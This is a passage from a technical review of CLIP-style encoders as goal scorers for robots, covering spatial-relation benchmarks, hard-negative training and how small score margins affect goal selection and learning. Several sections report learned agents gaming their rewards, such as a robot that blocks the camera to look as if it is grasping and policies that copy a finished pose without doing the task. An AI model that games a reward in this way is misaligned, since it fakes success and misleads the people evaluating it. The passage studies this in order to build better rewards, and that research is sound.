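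With weights of equal size, positive for open and negative for closed, this is close to an ordinary goal score. They also fitted the weights to labelled pictures, using 20 for most objects. As the right-hand side shows, this is the same as training a linear probe whose direction must be a combination of the sentence embeddings. The table gives the percentage accuracy on new pictures, with a range across three ways of fitting the weights.

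| Open or closed? | Test pictures | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator door | 20 | 100 | 95–100 |
| Refrigerator door | 20 | 85 | 95–100 |
| Room door | 20 | 80 | 90 |
| Cabinet door | 20 | 80 | 85–90 |
| Microwave door | 20 | 50 | 75–90 |
| Glass door | 20 | 50 | 70–90 |
| First four together | 80 | 74 | 91–96 |

The microwave is the clearest case. Equally weighted sentences did no better than chance, but a different weighting of similar sentences was right in at least 15 of 20 pictures. The image embedding must therefore change when the door opens, in a direction that the obvious sentences don't capture. The samples are small, and the fitting and test pictures probably show the same doors, so the fitted weights might not work in another kitchen.

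All of these pictures were labelled only open or closed. *STATUS Bench* (Ukai, Kurita and Inoue, 2025) tests finer differences, using 404 pairs of frames from head-camera videos with descriptions such as "a slightly opened door" and "a fully opened door". The eight models tested were generative models rather than contrastive encoders. The best, GPT-4o, matched both descriptions to the right frames in 64% of the pairs that differed significantly and 30% of those that differed slightly, where guessing gives 25%. These models are now old, but they did poorly on the kind of slight difference that separates a nearly open drawer from a fully open one.

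Ukai and colleagues argue that the model usually retains the detail internally. Its most common mistake was to give both frames the same answer, and when the researchers forced the two answers to differ, it got 73.8% of the pairs right. But guessing alone would get half of them right. If the model guessed whenever it couldn't tell the frames apart, it could tell them apart in just under half of the pairs.

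### Pictures with nearly the same embedding

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for pictures that CLIP confuses instead of starting from a list of states. They searched two large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. They then wrote 300 simple questions about the differences within these "CLIP-blind pairs", such as which way a dog is facing, and people answered 95.7% correctly. The differences fell into nine groups, one of which was the state or condition of an object.

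*Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024) reused the method and found obviously different images whose cosine similarities were between 0.96 and 0.99, so such pairs are evidently not rare. Both papers infer that CLIP must have missed or misencoded something in at least one image in each pair.

That inference goes too far. Two vectors of length one with a cosine of 0.95 are still

$$\sqrt{2(1-0.95)}\approx0.32$$

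apart, so a goal direction that happened to line up with the difference would give a margin of 0.32, which is very large for CLIP. Even a cosine of 0.99 leaves room for 0.14. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) makes a related point, that two images with opposite labels may share so much other content that they deserve similar embeddings. Frames from a fixed robot camera share nearly everything. What matters for a goal score is whether the small remaining difference is consistent and points towards the goal.

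Li, Koh and Du put the same questions, rewritten as captions, to CLIP and to generative models that use CLIP's frozen image encoder. CLIP matched both captions in 14% of the pairs, LLaVA-1.5 in 36%, and a similar model with a newer language model in 50%, compared with 25% for guessing. They reply to Tong and colleagues that the similarity search examined only the pooled embedding, while the patch vectors still contained much of the detail. CLIP's 14% is partly due to how the pairs were selected, since a CLIP model gives the two images in each pair similar embeddings. Selection explains the 50% less easily, though that model still failed on half the pairs.

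Tong and colleagues ran some encoders on these pairs at two resolutions, so their results also provide a check on the patch arithmetic. More pixels alone gave no reliable gain in the group for state and condition, which has only 15 pairs. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 matched 3 pairs at 224 pixels and 6 at 336, and SigLIP went from 8 to 9 with more pixels, but DFN, another CLIP-style encoder, fell from 11 to 8.

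### What a missed grasp looks like

With a drawer, the camera usually records the evidence and the question is what the encoder does with it. With a grasp, the evidence may never reach the camera. Suppose a camera stands one metre away at table height, and the gripper closes 4 cm in front of a block instead of around it. At the scale of the peg images, the block is 14 pixels wide. Moving it 4 cm further away shrinks it by

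$$14-\frac{14}{1.04}\approx0.5\ \text{pixels}$$

so the two pictures have nearly the same outline. A camera looking down at 30 degrees would show the same 4 cm as a shift of about 7 pixels, provided the arm isn't in the way.

The gap between the fingers is another clue, since it closes when they aren't holding anything. The gap is up to 14 pixels wide around the block, but only about 3 pixels around a pen 8 mm thick. From the side, one finger hides the other.

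People can also mistake a missed grasp for a successful one. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips and chose the one closer to the goal, and a simulated robot learned from their choices. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. The team added thick lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth. An encoder that scored the original clips highly would have made the same mistake, and no improvement to the encoder could supply the depth information missing from the clips.

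Calandra, Owens and colleagues (2017), in *The Feeling of Success*, measured how well a picture can predict whether a robot's grasp will hold. In 9,269 trials with 106 objects, a robot closed its gripper on an object and then tried to lift it. They trained neural networks to predict the outcome from what the sensors had recorded up to the moment the fingers had closed.

| Input | Correct predictions |
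|---|---|
| Chance | 61.8% |
| Colour images | 68.8% |
| Depth images from the same viewpoint | 73.2% |
| Touch sensors in both fingers | 75.6% |
| Colour images and touch | 77.8% |

The network with colour images was only 7 points better than chance, even though it had trained on thousands of grasps. A frozen encoder that compares the image with a sentence is unlikely to do better. Adding depth from the same viewpoint gained over 4 points, so some of what the colour images lacked was information about distance. The test is harder than spotting a clean miss, because a grasp can also fail through a weak grip or a slippery surface, which a still picture doesn't show. Vision models have improved enormously since 2017, but they still can't see contact that is blocked from view. *Integrating High-Resolution Tactile Sensing into Grasp Stability Prediction* (2022) found that a gripper blocking the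 view was a common cause of wrong predictions, even in a network that also received depth and touch.

An encoder's features may barely change when a gripper closes, even if the fingers are in plain view. In *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) tracked the features of frozen encoders, including CLIP, through a recorded demonstration of a robot picking up a box. The features of frames in which the gripper closed often formed one tight cluster, because only the fingers moved. Frames of the gripper going down and coming back up also had similar features, since they differed mainly in the height of the object. A missed grasp removes that difference, because the object stays on the table.

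These clusters come from a two-dimensional projection that keeps only the largest variations, so the plot may not show a small but consistent change. However, Tsagkas and colleagues did find a practical drawback, as their robots succeeded more often when they also received the number of the current time step. The time step can indicate that the robot should be lifting by now, but not whether there is anything in the gripper.

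Lifting helps because the object's movement is visible even when the contact between hand and object is hidden. *Temporal Visuo-Tactile Learning for Dexterous Grasp Stability* (2026) labels a grasp as stable if the object ends up at least 50 mm higher, which is about 17 pixels at the scale of the peg images. The height is measured with a depth camera and an outline of the object from the segmentation model SAM 3. When the robot's hand hides the object from SAM 3, the method compares the commanded finger positions with the actual ones, because fingers that stop short have probably closed on something.

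In *When Does Touch Matter?* (2026), a robot that relied on vision often discovered a bad grasp only when the lift failed, and then repeated the whole cycle. With touch sensors, it detected weak contact and adjusted its grip before lifting. For a goal such as "the block is in the gripper", a score from a frame taken before the lift is therefore much less trustworthy than one from a frame taken after it. Even the later frame can mislead if it happens to resemble the goal. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that CLIP can get the direction of progress wrong when a frame's similarity to the goal doesn't match how close the task is to completion.

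### Finding where the evidence disappears

A low margin by itself doesn't reveal whether the camera, the encoder or the comparison is to blame. Someone with a few dozen labelled successes and near misses can find out by checking the stages in order:

1. Show a person the full camera frames. If the person can't tell success from failure, the image never showed it, and the robot needs another viewpoint, a lift or a sensor in the gripper.
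2. Show the same frames at the encoder's input size. A frame 480 pixels high loses more than half its height when software shrinks it to 224, and a detail 15 pixels wide becomes one of 7. If the person now fails, cropping or a larger input should help.
3. Train probes on the patch vectors and on the pooled embedding, as in the experiment proposed for left and right, to see whether pooling has lost the detail.
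4. If both probes succeed but the goal score fails, change the goal. The microwave door was probably a case of this, and there a better mixture of sentences was enough.

In the third step, the arm should end in the same place after near misses as after successes. If it retreats after every success and stays put after every failure, a probe can score perfectly from the arm's position alone.

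## Whether larger models and harder training examples remove the weakness

If CLIP ignores spatial relations because its training never required them, better training examples should help, and a robot could still use the retrained encoder frozen. Researchers have tried this since 2022, mostly by adding hard negatives, and encoders have also grown much larger. Both changes raise benchmark scores, but scores can rise for reasons that don't help a robot.

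### How NegCLIP learns from wrong captions

Yuksekgonul and colleagues followed their ARO results with NegCLIP, a CLIP model that they trained further on COCO photographs. The method has three steps:

1. A grammar parser labels the words of each caption, and a program swaps two words or phrases of the same kind. "The horse is eating the grass" becomes "the grass is eating the horse".
2. The batch also receives pictures that CLIP finds similar to those already in it, with their own true and altered captions.
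3. Every picture then has to score higher with its own caption than with all the other captions, including the altered ones.

With $y'_j$ for the altered copy of caption $y_j$, the half of the loss that starts from the pictures becomes

$$-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}+\sum_j e^{t\,x_i\cdot y'_j}}$$

The caption-to-image half of NegCLIP's training loss uses only the true captions, because altered ones such as "the grass is eating the horse" have no matching pictures. NegCLIP is therefore trained to choose between captions for one picture, while a robot has to choose between pictures for one sentence.

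NegCLIP raised accuracy on ARO from 59% to 81% on relations and from 62% to 71% on attributes. The relations score is an average, though, and NegCLIP stayed at chance when Li and colleagues tested it on the left-right cases alone.

### Wrong captions that need no picture

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that models without access to the pictures could beat the best image-text models on earlier benchmarks by choosing the more plausible or more grammatical caption. For example, a reader can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the picture.

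A text encoder can use the same shortcut during training, lowering NegCLIP's loss by placing odd sentences slightly further from every picture without encoding any relation. This changes only the part of the score that depends on the caption alone. When a robot compares images under one goal sentence, that part is the same for every image and cancels out.

SugarCrepe uses a language model to write fluent wrong captions, then filters the examples until text alone gives no advantage. Two text-only scorers reach 49.4% and 50.0% on its relation cases, and people reach 97%. In tests by Miranda and colleagues, NegCLIP scores 83.6% over the whole benchmark, compared with 73.0% for CLIP. Odd wording therefore can't explain all of NegCLIP's improvement, although the gain is about half as large as on ARO's relations.

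Which encoder scores best also depends on the benchmark. Garg and Shani scored three encoders with one script, counting every case equally. Guessing gives 50% in each column.

| Encoder | ARO, relations | SugarCrepe, relation replaced | SugarCrepe, objects swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 51.8% | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 53.3% | 65.3% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP B/16 | 46.3% | 70.6% | 60.3% |

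SigLIP has the best score in the middle column and the worst in the first. Much of this disagreement between the tests comes from what they change in the captions. SugarCrepe's relation cases replace a word, so even an encoder that ignores word order could tell the captions apart. A high score on "relations" may therefore show only that an encoder distinguishes "on" from "under". ARO's relation cases swap the two objects and keep every word. Most of them concern left and right, which may explain why all three encoders do better on SugarCrepe's swapped objects.

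### Harmless rewordings

An encoder that learns to reject captions altered to be wrong, called "hard negatives", may also reject correct ones. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) added "hard positives" to a test, which are captions reworded without changing their meaning. CLIP's performance fell by 12.9%, or by up to 38.7% in versions trained on hard negatives. Training on both kinds of caption reduced the problem.

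SugarCrepe++, an extension of SugarCrepe, tests for this by giving each picture two correct captions in different words and one wrong caption. An encoder passes only if both correct captions outscore the wrong one, which would happen a third of the time with random scores. *Concrete Jungle* (Im, Madhwal and Gupta, 2026) compares several retrained versions of CLIP on SugarCrepe++. The last column shows Winoground's group score, for which chance is 16.7%.

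| Encoder | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ | Winoground, group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.4 | 59.4 | 7.5 |
| NegCLIP | 82.5 | 62.8 | 8.0 |
| TripletCLIP | 82.5 | 58.4 | 7.0 |
| CE-CLIP | 85.3 | 47.7 | 5.0 |
| DeGLA | 89.2 | 62.8 | 7.3 |

CE-CLIP gained 10 points on SugarCrepe but lost 12 on SugarCrepe++. Its training explicitly pushes each altered caption away from the original in the text space, and probably pushes some rewordings away too. NegCLIP and DeGLA improved on both benchmarks, so training on harder examples doesn't always cause such a loss. But they gained only about 3 points on SugarCrepe++, and every encoder in the table scores well below chance on Winoground.

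### Two training methods from 2026

Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) describe a related weakness in CLIP in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*. If "elephants" fits a picture, adding a false detail such as "away from the log" should lower the score. In 509 checked cases on COCO photographs, CLIP gave the longer, false caption the lower score only 34.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the added detail was a relation, the figure was 27.8%.

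CS-CLIP uses a language model to split each training caption into objects and relations and write a wrong version of each part. For example, "horse near barn" becomes "horse inside barn". Training keeps NegCLIP's loss on whole captions and adds a loss that teaches the model to score the picture higher with the correct part than with the wrong one. Accuracy on false relations rose to 79.2%, compared with 45.5% for NegCLIP.

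Most of the improvement came from training on wrong relations. When Kargi and colleagues instead trained on whole captions, without splitting them, accuracy on false relations reached 82.7% with both wrong objects and wrong relations in the training, compared with 36.5% with wrong objects alone. This is good evidence for the incentive argument, because the encoder became sensitive to relations once the training contrasted them. Reaching 82.7% also required retraining both encoders. Retraining only the text encoder gave 50.6%, and retraining only the image encoder gave 47.1%.

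CS-CLIP's 79.2% is partly due to the test resembling its training, because the same language model wrote the wrong details for both. When another language model wrote the test details, CS-CLIP scored 63.4% on relations, compared with 21.3% for CLIP. On a different collection of photographs, CS-CLIP scored 63.2% and CLIP scored 24.2%, so most of the improvement remained in both tests.

The results on choosing pictures are less encouraging. On 16 established benchmarks, CS-CLIP chose the right caption 57.8% of the time, compared with 52.0% for CLIP. Where the benchmarks also supplied a second picture, it matched both captions to the right pictures 39.8% of the time, but ordinary further training on COCO, without wrong captions, achieved 39.4%. The hard negatives therefore helped almost entirely with choosing between captions, which a robot with one goal sentence never does. CS-CLIP also became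 worse at naming objects. Its average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 59.9%, although ordinary COCO training accounts for nearly half of that loss.

Im and colleagues looked at how strongly hard negatives affect training. Under CLIP's loss, each wrong caption pushes on the encoder in proportion to its share of the softmax, the fraction inside the logarithm. In batches of about a thousand pairs, the easy wrong captions took at least 72% of the total push, which left little for the captions that differ in one detail. Their method, Slipform, therefore adds an offset $m$ to the hard negative's score when it computes the loss. This multiplies its weight relative to the others by $e^{m}$. If a hard negative had 20% of the push, an offset of 2 would raise that to

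$$\frac{0.2\,e^{2}}{0.2\,e^{2}+0.8}\approx 65\%$$

The offset varies from −2 to 2 with the concreteness of the altered word, which is how directly people can perceive what the word names. Changing "dog" visibly changes the picture, while changing an abstract word may not. Slipform also uses an image generator to illustrate each wrong caption, so the encoder has to tell pictures apart too.

Slipform scored 83.0 on SugarCrepe and 66.2 on SugarCrepe++, the highest SugarCrepe++ score in the comparison. It improved at rejecting wrong captions without becoming less tolerant of rewordings. The concreteness rule, which varies the offset, added little. It averaged 54.18 over the compositional tests, compared with 54.07 for a fixed offset of 1. Slipform's group score on Winoground was 7.75, almost the same as CLIP's.

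### Gains that stay with familiar pictures

Most of these encoders were trained on COCO, and SugarCrepe's pictures also come from COCO, so Miranda and colleagues also tested retrained encoders on their own rendered scenes of coloured shapes. The last two columns show group scores.

| Encoder | SugarCrepe | BiVLC, swapped captions | Rendered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.0 | 13.7 | 1.4 |
| NegCLIP | 83.6 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
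| TripletCLIP | 82.6 | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| FSC-CLIP | 85.1 | 19.2 | 1.2 |
| X-VLM | 81.9 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| FineCLIP | 80.6 | 8.6 | 1.4 |

All five retrained encoders gained at least 7 points on SugarCrepe, but none gained even half a point on the rendered scenes. Training Perception Encoder on COCO examples with both generated wrong captions and pictures matching those captions raised its score on BiVLC's swaps from 13.4 to 43.7, but BiVLC also derives from COCO. On the rendered scenes, its score rose only from 8.5 to 9.8.

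The rendered scenes test colour, size, material and quantity rather than position, and they look less like a kitchen than COCO images do. The results on them show that a gain on SugarCrepe doesn't guarantee a gain elsewhere, but they don't show that a retrained encoder would fail on a robot's camera images.

Delisle and Perona's *CompoSET* (2026) comes closer to a robot's situation. They started from 80 realistic generated scenes and had an image model change one detail at a time, such as a colour, a count, a spatial relation or an object's state. About 8% of the pixels change within a pair, compared with 97% in earlier benchmarks, and one of the researchers checked all 1,776 pairs. In October 2026, all 22 contrastive encoders they tested scored at or below chance.

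Part of this result follows from the arithmetic of the group score. When the two pictures are nearly identical, $x_1-x_2$ is short, so the interaction $e$ is small. The preference for one caption,

$$b=\tfrac14\,(x_1+x_2)\cdot(y_1-y_2),$$

need not shrink at all. An encoder that faintly registers the change will then fail because it prefers one caption for both pictures. The below-chance scores therefore overstate the difficulty for a robot with one goal sentence, but the robot still has to work with the same small difference between the pictures.

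### Above, under, left and right

*Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) is the largest recent test of spatial relations. An image generator drew random pairs of objects in one of four relations (over, under, left or right), on either a plain white background or in a full scene. An object detector and a generative model then removed incorrect pictures. Each encoder chose between the true caption and one with the objects swapped. For pictures with three objects, it chose among six orderings.

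| Encoder | Two objects, white | Two objects, scene | Three objects, scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 53.9 | 61.5 | 27.2 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 58.2 | 70.8 | 36.8 |
| SigLIP B/16 | 56.8 | 71.7 | 34.3 |
| SigLIP 2, base | 57.4 | 73.4 | 38.4 |
| SigLIP 2, large | 59.1 | 75.2 | 39.8 |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 57.4 | 75.9 | 40.4 |
| People | 97.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 |

Current encoders do clearly better than chance in realistic scenes, which is evidence that they record something about arrangement. On a white background, they do only slightly better than chance. Sbrolli and colleagues suggest that a full scene provides geometric cues, such as a floor. Scenes may also make usual arrangements easier to recognise, so that the encoder can choose the likelier caption. A language model given only the captions scored 51.2%, so a simple preference for plausible sentences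 is unlikely to explain the encoders' results.

The encoders did better on vertical relations than on horizontal ones, mostly because of "under". Averaged over the 20 encoders, accuracy was 73% for "under", 66% for "above", 65% for "right" and 61% for "left". The generator also had the most trouble drawing "under", so fewer of those pictures passed the filter, and the ones that did may mostly show ordinary arrangements, such as a stool under a table. If so, the advantage comes from the selection of pictures rather than from better encoding of vertical relations.

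Hard negatives helped more here than on the rendered shapes. With two objects on a white background, NegCLIP scored 60.1% and TripletCLIP 65.2%, while the best of the 20 ordinary encoders scored 59.1%. In full scenes, NegCLIP scored 66.8% and TripletCLIP 72.4%. These gains may be partly due to other differences between the models. The baseline that Sbrolli and colleagues list has the same scores as their open reproduction of CLIP (54.3% and 62.2%), whereas NegCLIP started from OpenAI's original. TripletCLIP also trained on generated pictures, which were closer in style to the test pictures. Even so, these are gains on position with random pairs of objects, and they are the best evidence that the benefit of hard negatives can carry over.

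### What size adds

Larger models recognise objects better, so they can score higher on a test that mixes objects with relations without being any better at relations. Model size has only a small effect on relations alone. In Auto-Comp's full scenes, CLIP gained 9 points from ViT-B/16 to ViT-H/14, but those two models also differ in their training data. SigLIP 2 gained 2.5 points from its base model to its giant one, and nothing on a white background. Switching from CLIP to SigLIP at the same size, which changed the loss and the training data, added 10 points in full scenes.

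Hoehing and colleagues' flat left-right results and Garg and Shani's probe of wider text encoders fit the same pattern. CS-CLIP most clearly separates the effect of model size on objects from its effect on relations. As its image encoder grew from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14, accuracy on false objects rose from 73.6% to 86.6%, while accuracy on false relations fell from 79.2% to 74.1%.

Size did decide whether Rocamonde's humanoid learned to kneel, but kneeling doesn't depend on how two objects are arranged.

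### Small encoders that do learn left from right

Training on web captions or adding parameters does not reliably teach a model left-right relations, but the very small models in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking* (ICML 2026) learned them with CLIP's loss. Each picture is a row of ten pixels containing one or two objects, each one pixel wide. A typical caption is "3 is on the left of 7", where the numbers stand for kinds of object. Five kinds appeared only on their own during training, and each test picture paired two of those five.

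Accuracy on these new pairs rose to a high level as the training pairs included more kinds of object. Showing each pair in more positions made little difference. An encoder can presumably memorise each pair when there are few kinds, but with many it needs a rule that doesn't depend on what the objects are.

The study found such a rule in the image encoder's attention. Before the softmax, the attention that a patch receives from the summary vector is mostly the sum of a part that depends on the object and a part that depends on the position. In some attention heads, the position part rises steadily from left to right. With $\ell$ for the object part and $p$ for the position part, the right-hand object receives more attention whenever

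$$p_{\text{right}}-p_{\text{left}}>\ell_{\text{left}}-\ell_{\text{right}}$$

If the slope is steep enough, this holds whichever object is on the right. Suppose the right-hand object then gets a weight of 0.7 and the left-hand one 0.3, and $v$ is the vector that each object contributes. The two arrangements become

$$0.3\,v_{\text{block}}+0.7\,v_{\text{bowl}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.7\,v_{\text{block}}+0.3\,v_{\text{bowl}}$$

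Pooling by a weighted sum can thus preserve the order, because the weights depend on position. The rule also works for new objects, unlike the separate entry for each coloured object that Uselis and colleagues found in CLIP. Some heads in the text encoder similarly gave more attention to the object named first.

When the researchers removed the slope from the trained encoder, it could still tell which two objects were present, but its accuracy on their order dropped to nearly 50%. Removing position from the vectors that the attention adds up had the same effect, so the slope is necessary but probably not the whole mechanism. A version with 4-by-4-pixel pictures developed the same slope and matched 98% of the new pairs correctly.

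These pictures leave out most of what makes photographs difficult. Each object has one fixed code, no size or shading, and no background to confuse it with. A real object covers many patches, and its appearance changes with its position and the camera angle. The training data are also unusual because every caption of two objects states their relation. With 15 kinds in the training pairs, ten pictures of each ordered pair and batches of 50, a batch contains on average about five pairs of pictures that show the same objects in opposite orders. A batch of web captions rarely contains any. The study shows that a CLIP-style encoder can learn the relation when matching pictures to captions depends on it. It doesn't show that CLIP has learned the relation, or that the same slope would be enough for photographs.

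### What would count as a cure

A useful test for a retrained encoder needs two pictures from one camera, $x_1$ with the block left of the bowl and $x_2$ with the two swapped. It also needs three sentences: "block left of bowl" ($y_1$), the equivalent "bowl right of block" ($\hat y_1$), and "bowl left of block" ($y_2$). The encoder should satisfy

$$(x_1-x_2)\cdot y_1>0,\qquad (x_1-x_2)\cdot\hat y_1>0,\qquad (x_1-x_2)\cdot y_2<0$$

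A bag-of-words encoder fails because it gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ the same vector. An encoder that has only learned to give unusual sentences low scores gains no advantage, because every comparison is between pictures. An encoder that treats any reordering as a change of meaning fails on $\hat y_1$, which names the objects in reverse order but describes the same scene.

The test should use objects, rooms and camera positions that are absent from the training data, with wording from people or from a language model that had no part in the training. Existing benchmarks each cover only part of this. SugarCrepe++ tests rewordings against a single picture, Auto-Comp tests positions against a single picture, and CompoSET tests small edits to a scene without alternative wordings. If an encoder improved on all three inequalities in unfamiliar rooms, with no more errors on $\hat y_1$ than on $y_1$, that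 would be good evidence that it registers the relation.

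## What a small margin does to goal selection and learning

The geometry of the embeddings limits how large the margin between a success and a near miss can be. For a given margin, the amount of irrelevant variation in the score determines how often a near miss scores higher than a success. The harm depends on how the score is used, because a score too weak to stop a robot at the right moment may still help it learn.

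### How far apart two scores can be

Take one camera image with embedding $x$ and two captions with embeddings $y_1$ and $y_2$, whose cosine similarity is $c$. All three vectors have length one, so

$$|x\cdot y_1-x\cdot y_2|=|x\cdot(y_1-y_2)|\le\lVert y_1-y_2\rVert=\sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

The inequality holds because a vector's dot product with a unit vector can't exceed the vector's length. Garg and Shani measured a similarity of 0.992 between captions that differ in one relation, which would give a limit of 0.126. They measured it before CLIP's final projection and on longer captions.

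The real difference is usually far smaller, because an image reaches the limit only if its embedding points exactly along $y_1-y_2$. In 512 dimensions, the size of a ViT-B/32 embedding, a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{512}\approx0.044$ with any given direction, which would give a difference of about 0.006. Image embeddings aren't random, but training on web captions puts little pressure on CLIP to align them with the difference between two opposite arrangements.

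The same argument limits the margin between two images under one goal $g$. If the images have similarity $c'$, then

$$|m|=|(x^{+}-x^{-})\cdot g|\le\sqrt{2(1-c')}$$

Suppose the frames with the block on the left ($x_1$) and the bowl on the left ($x_2$) have a similarity of 0.98, an invented but plausible figure. The margin for either goal is then at most 0.2. The margins for the two opposite goals also limit each other, because their sum is

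$$m_1+m_2=(x_1-x_2)\cdot(y_1-y_2)\le0.2\times0.126\approx0.025$$

A margin of 0.05 on "block left of bowl" would therefore mean a margin of −0.025 or worse on "bowl left of block". Testing only one of these goals could make the score look much better than it is.

### When a shadow outweighs the goal

The next numbers are illustrative. Suppose the arm's position, shadows and other irrelevant details move each image's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.01$. If these amounts are independent and normally distributed, the gap between a success and a near miss has mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. The near miss wins with probability

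$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a margin of 0.002 the robot ranks the pair wrongly about 44% of the time, and with a margin of 0.03 about 2% of the time.

Averaging several frames reduces the error only if the irrelevant details change between them. Making a margin of 0.002 as reliable as one of 0.03 would take 225 independent frames, but frames a fraction of a second apart usually aren't independent, because they contain the same shadows.

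### The best of a thousand frames

Choosing the frame with the highest score favors frames whose shadows and arm positions happen to raise the score. If this noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest-scoring of 1,000 frames with the same true state will score about 3.2 standard deviations, or 0.032, above their average. That is sixteen times a margin of 0.002 between a success and a near miss.

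| Margin | Near miss outscores success in a single pair | Highest-scoring frame shows a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 44% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 24% | 15% |
| 0.03 | 2% | 97% |

A blind pick would find a success 1% of the time, so the smallest margin helps, but hardly enough to be useful.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a general formula for this effect. If a score is the true value $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, each extra point of score brings on average

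$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true value. When half the frames show a success, $\operatorname{Var}(X)=m^2/4$. The goal then accounts for about 1% of any extra score at a margin of 0.002 and 69% at 0.03. (For a goal that is either met or not, this is the best straight-line approximation rather than an exact result.)

If the noise is normally distributed, searching more frames wastes effort but doesn't make the expected pick worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are more common, as in a power-law distribution, pushing the score higher can reduce the true value. In the simulations in *Whether or Where?* (2026), the selected candidate kept improving as the choice grew to 512 candidates when errors were normal, but improved and then got worse when errors were heavy-tailed.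 A reflection that occasionally raises the score by 0.1 may therefore matter more than the ordinary flicker that $\sigma$ measures.

A robot in training has even more opportunity to exploit the score, because it controls some of the irrelevant details. If one arm pose adds 0.05 to the score and finishing the task adds 0.002, the robot gains 25 times as much from the pose.

### Choosing a goal frame

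Some robots pick the highest-scoring stored image and then try to reproduce it. Each image scores nearly the same for "block left of bowl" as for "block right of bowl", so both instructions may select the same frame. For the drawer, the top frame may show it half open if the collection contains many such frames and the arm is in a position that raises the score. If the top frame shows a missed grasp, the robot will try to reproduce an empty grip. When the selected frame is wrong, the robot may reproduce it perfectly and still fail the task.

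Zakharov and Whiteson (2025), in *GoalLadder*, replaced the cosine with repeated comparisons by a generative model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model sees two frames and says which is closer to the goal. Each frame has a rating like a chess player's, and a frame with rating $e_i$ has an expected result against one with rating $e_j$ of

$$E_i=\frac{1}{1+10^{(e_j-e_i)/C}}$$

where $C$ sets the scale. A frame's rating rises when it does better than expected and falls when it does worse, so one mistaken comparison doesn't settle the choice. The robot then learns to approach the top-rated frame, with distance measured by a small image encoder trained on its own experience. It succeeded about 95% of the time on average over two simple control problems and five Meta-World tasks. The CLIP cosine reward failed almost entirely.

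Repeating a CLIP comparison can't help in the same way, because the same two frames always get the same scores. A generative model may repeat its mistakes too, but the ranking compares each frame with many others.

### Stopping at a threshold

If a robot stops when the score passes a fixed value, ranking the two frames in a pair correctly is not enough. Even with a margin of 0.03, a threshold halfway between the two averages misjudges about 7% of frames. If the robot checks 50 independent frames of a near miss, there is a 97% chance that at least one passes the threshold. Real frames resemble each other, which makes false stops rarer, but a robot that moves its arm while checking still has many chances to stop early.

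*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sets its threshold so that a fixed share of example successes pass. This limits how many successes are missed, but not how many failures pass. In the illustrative case, a threshold that passes 90% of successes also passes 4% of near misses when the margin is 0.03 and 86% when it is 0.002.

A threshold low enough to accept one arrangement of the block and bowl will probably accept the other. The drawer's score may flatten before the drawer is fully open, so a slight change in lighting could determine where the robot stops. The robot should lift the block before checking the grasp.

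### Rewarding a robot that learns

In *ARM-FM*, the player learned nothing from CLIP similarity in MiniGrid. The goal sentences described several events at once, such as opening a door and reaching the goal room. The reward also used Rocamonde and colleagues' baseline correction, with a baseline sentence describing the player as far from the goal, with no key and no open door.

The paper hypothesizes that CLIP struggles with spatial relations and with pictures as abstract as MiniGrid's. It didn't test these causes separately, and the wording of the goals may have been a third cause. One goal describes the player as having picked up two keys, which a single frame can't show if the player picked them up earlier. The paper's own method learned the tasks, but its rewards came from short programs that read the game's internal state, so the comparison doesn't isolate CLIP's contribution.

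The earlier study *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows what a robot learns from a misaligned score. It used similarity from LIV, an encoder designed for robotics, on ten Meta-World tasks. In the window task, the gripper moved close to the window but never touched the handle. In the door task, it went straight to where it would have been after opening the door. The robot had learned the arm position of a finished attempt without completing the task.

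Their correction keeps the encoder frozen and adds two small trainable networks, one after the image embedding and one after the text embedding. For a frame $o^{+}$ from a successful attempt and a frame $o^{-}$ from a failed one, the training loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;r(o^{-})-r(o^{+})+\delta\big)$$

where $r$ is the corrected similarity. The loss reaches zero only when the successful frame leads by at least $\delta$, so it directly trains a margin. Within a successful attempt, later frames must also outscore earlier ones. Before the first success, the method ranks frames by their distance from a goal picture. A second controller, trained only on the success signal, takes turns controlling the robot so that it doesn't get stuck in a high-scoring pose.

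The table gives success rates in percent, from five training runs per task.

| Reward | Ten tasks | Opening a drawer | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success signal only | 37 | 20 | 50 |
| Success signal and LIV similarity | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with the second controller | 54 | 40 | 80 |
| FuRL | 76 | 80 | 100 |
| Success signal and CLIP similarity | 38 | 0 | 60 |
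| FuRL with CLIP | 70 | 80 | 100 |

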